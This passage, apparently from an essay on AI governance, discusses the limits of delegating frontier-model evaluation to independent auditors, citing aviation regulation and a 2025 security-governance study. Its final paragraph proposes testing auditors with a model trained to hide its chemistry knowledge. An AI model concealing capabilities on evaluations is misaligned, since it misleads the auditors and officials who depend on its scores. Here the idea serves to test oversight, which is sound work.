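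Aviation regulation shows the risk of delegating too much. Amodei named the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as a model for AI oversight, but the paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen when a regulator lets a manufacturer certify too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrides safety. An independent auditor would have fewer conflicts of interest than Boeing's own staff, but officials could defer to it in the same way if none of them could challenge its findings.

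*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that governments can't outsource everything. It examines seven American security systems, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare, and finds that they worked less well when the body in charge lacked authority, resources or expertise, or when requirements, checks or penalties were weak. The study is about protecting models from theft rather than judging what they can do, but an official deciding whether to trust a hacking test needs at least as much expertise as one checking a company's security.

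Governments could also test auditors on problems with known answers. A few experts could take an open-weight model, train it to hide its knowledge of chemistry, and ask each auditor to assess it. An auditor that accepted the model's low score would fail, and officials could recognise the failure without understanding the auditor's methods. This would cost much less than retesting dozens of commercial models, and a government could repeat it with new tricks each year. But somebody in the government, or at a research centre it trusted, would still have to prepare the model and know that it had the hidden ability.
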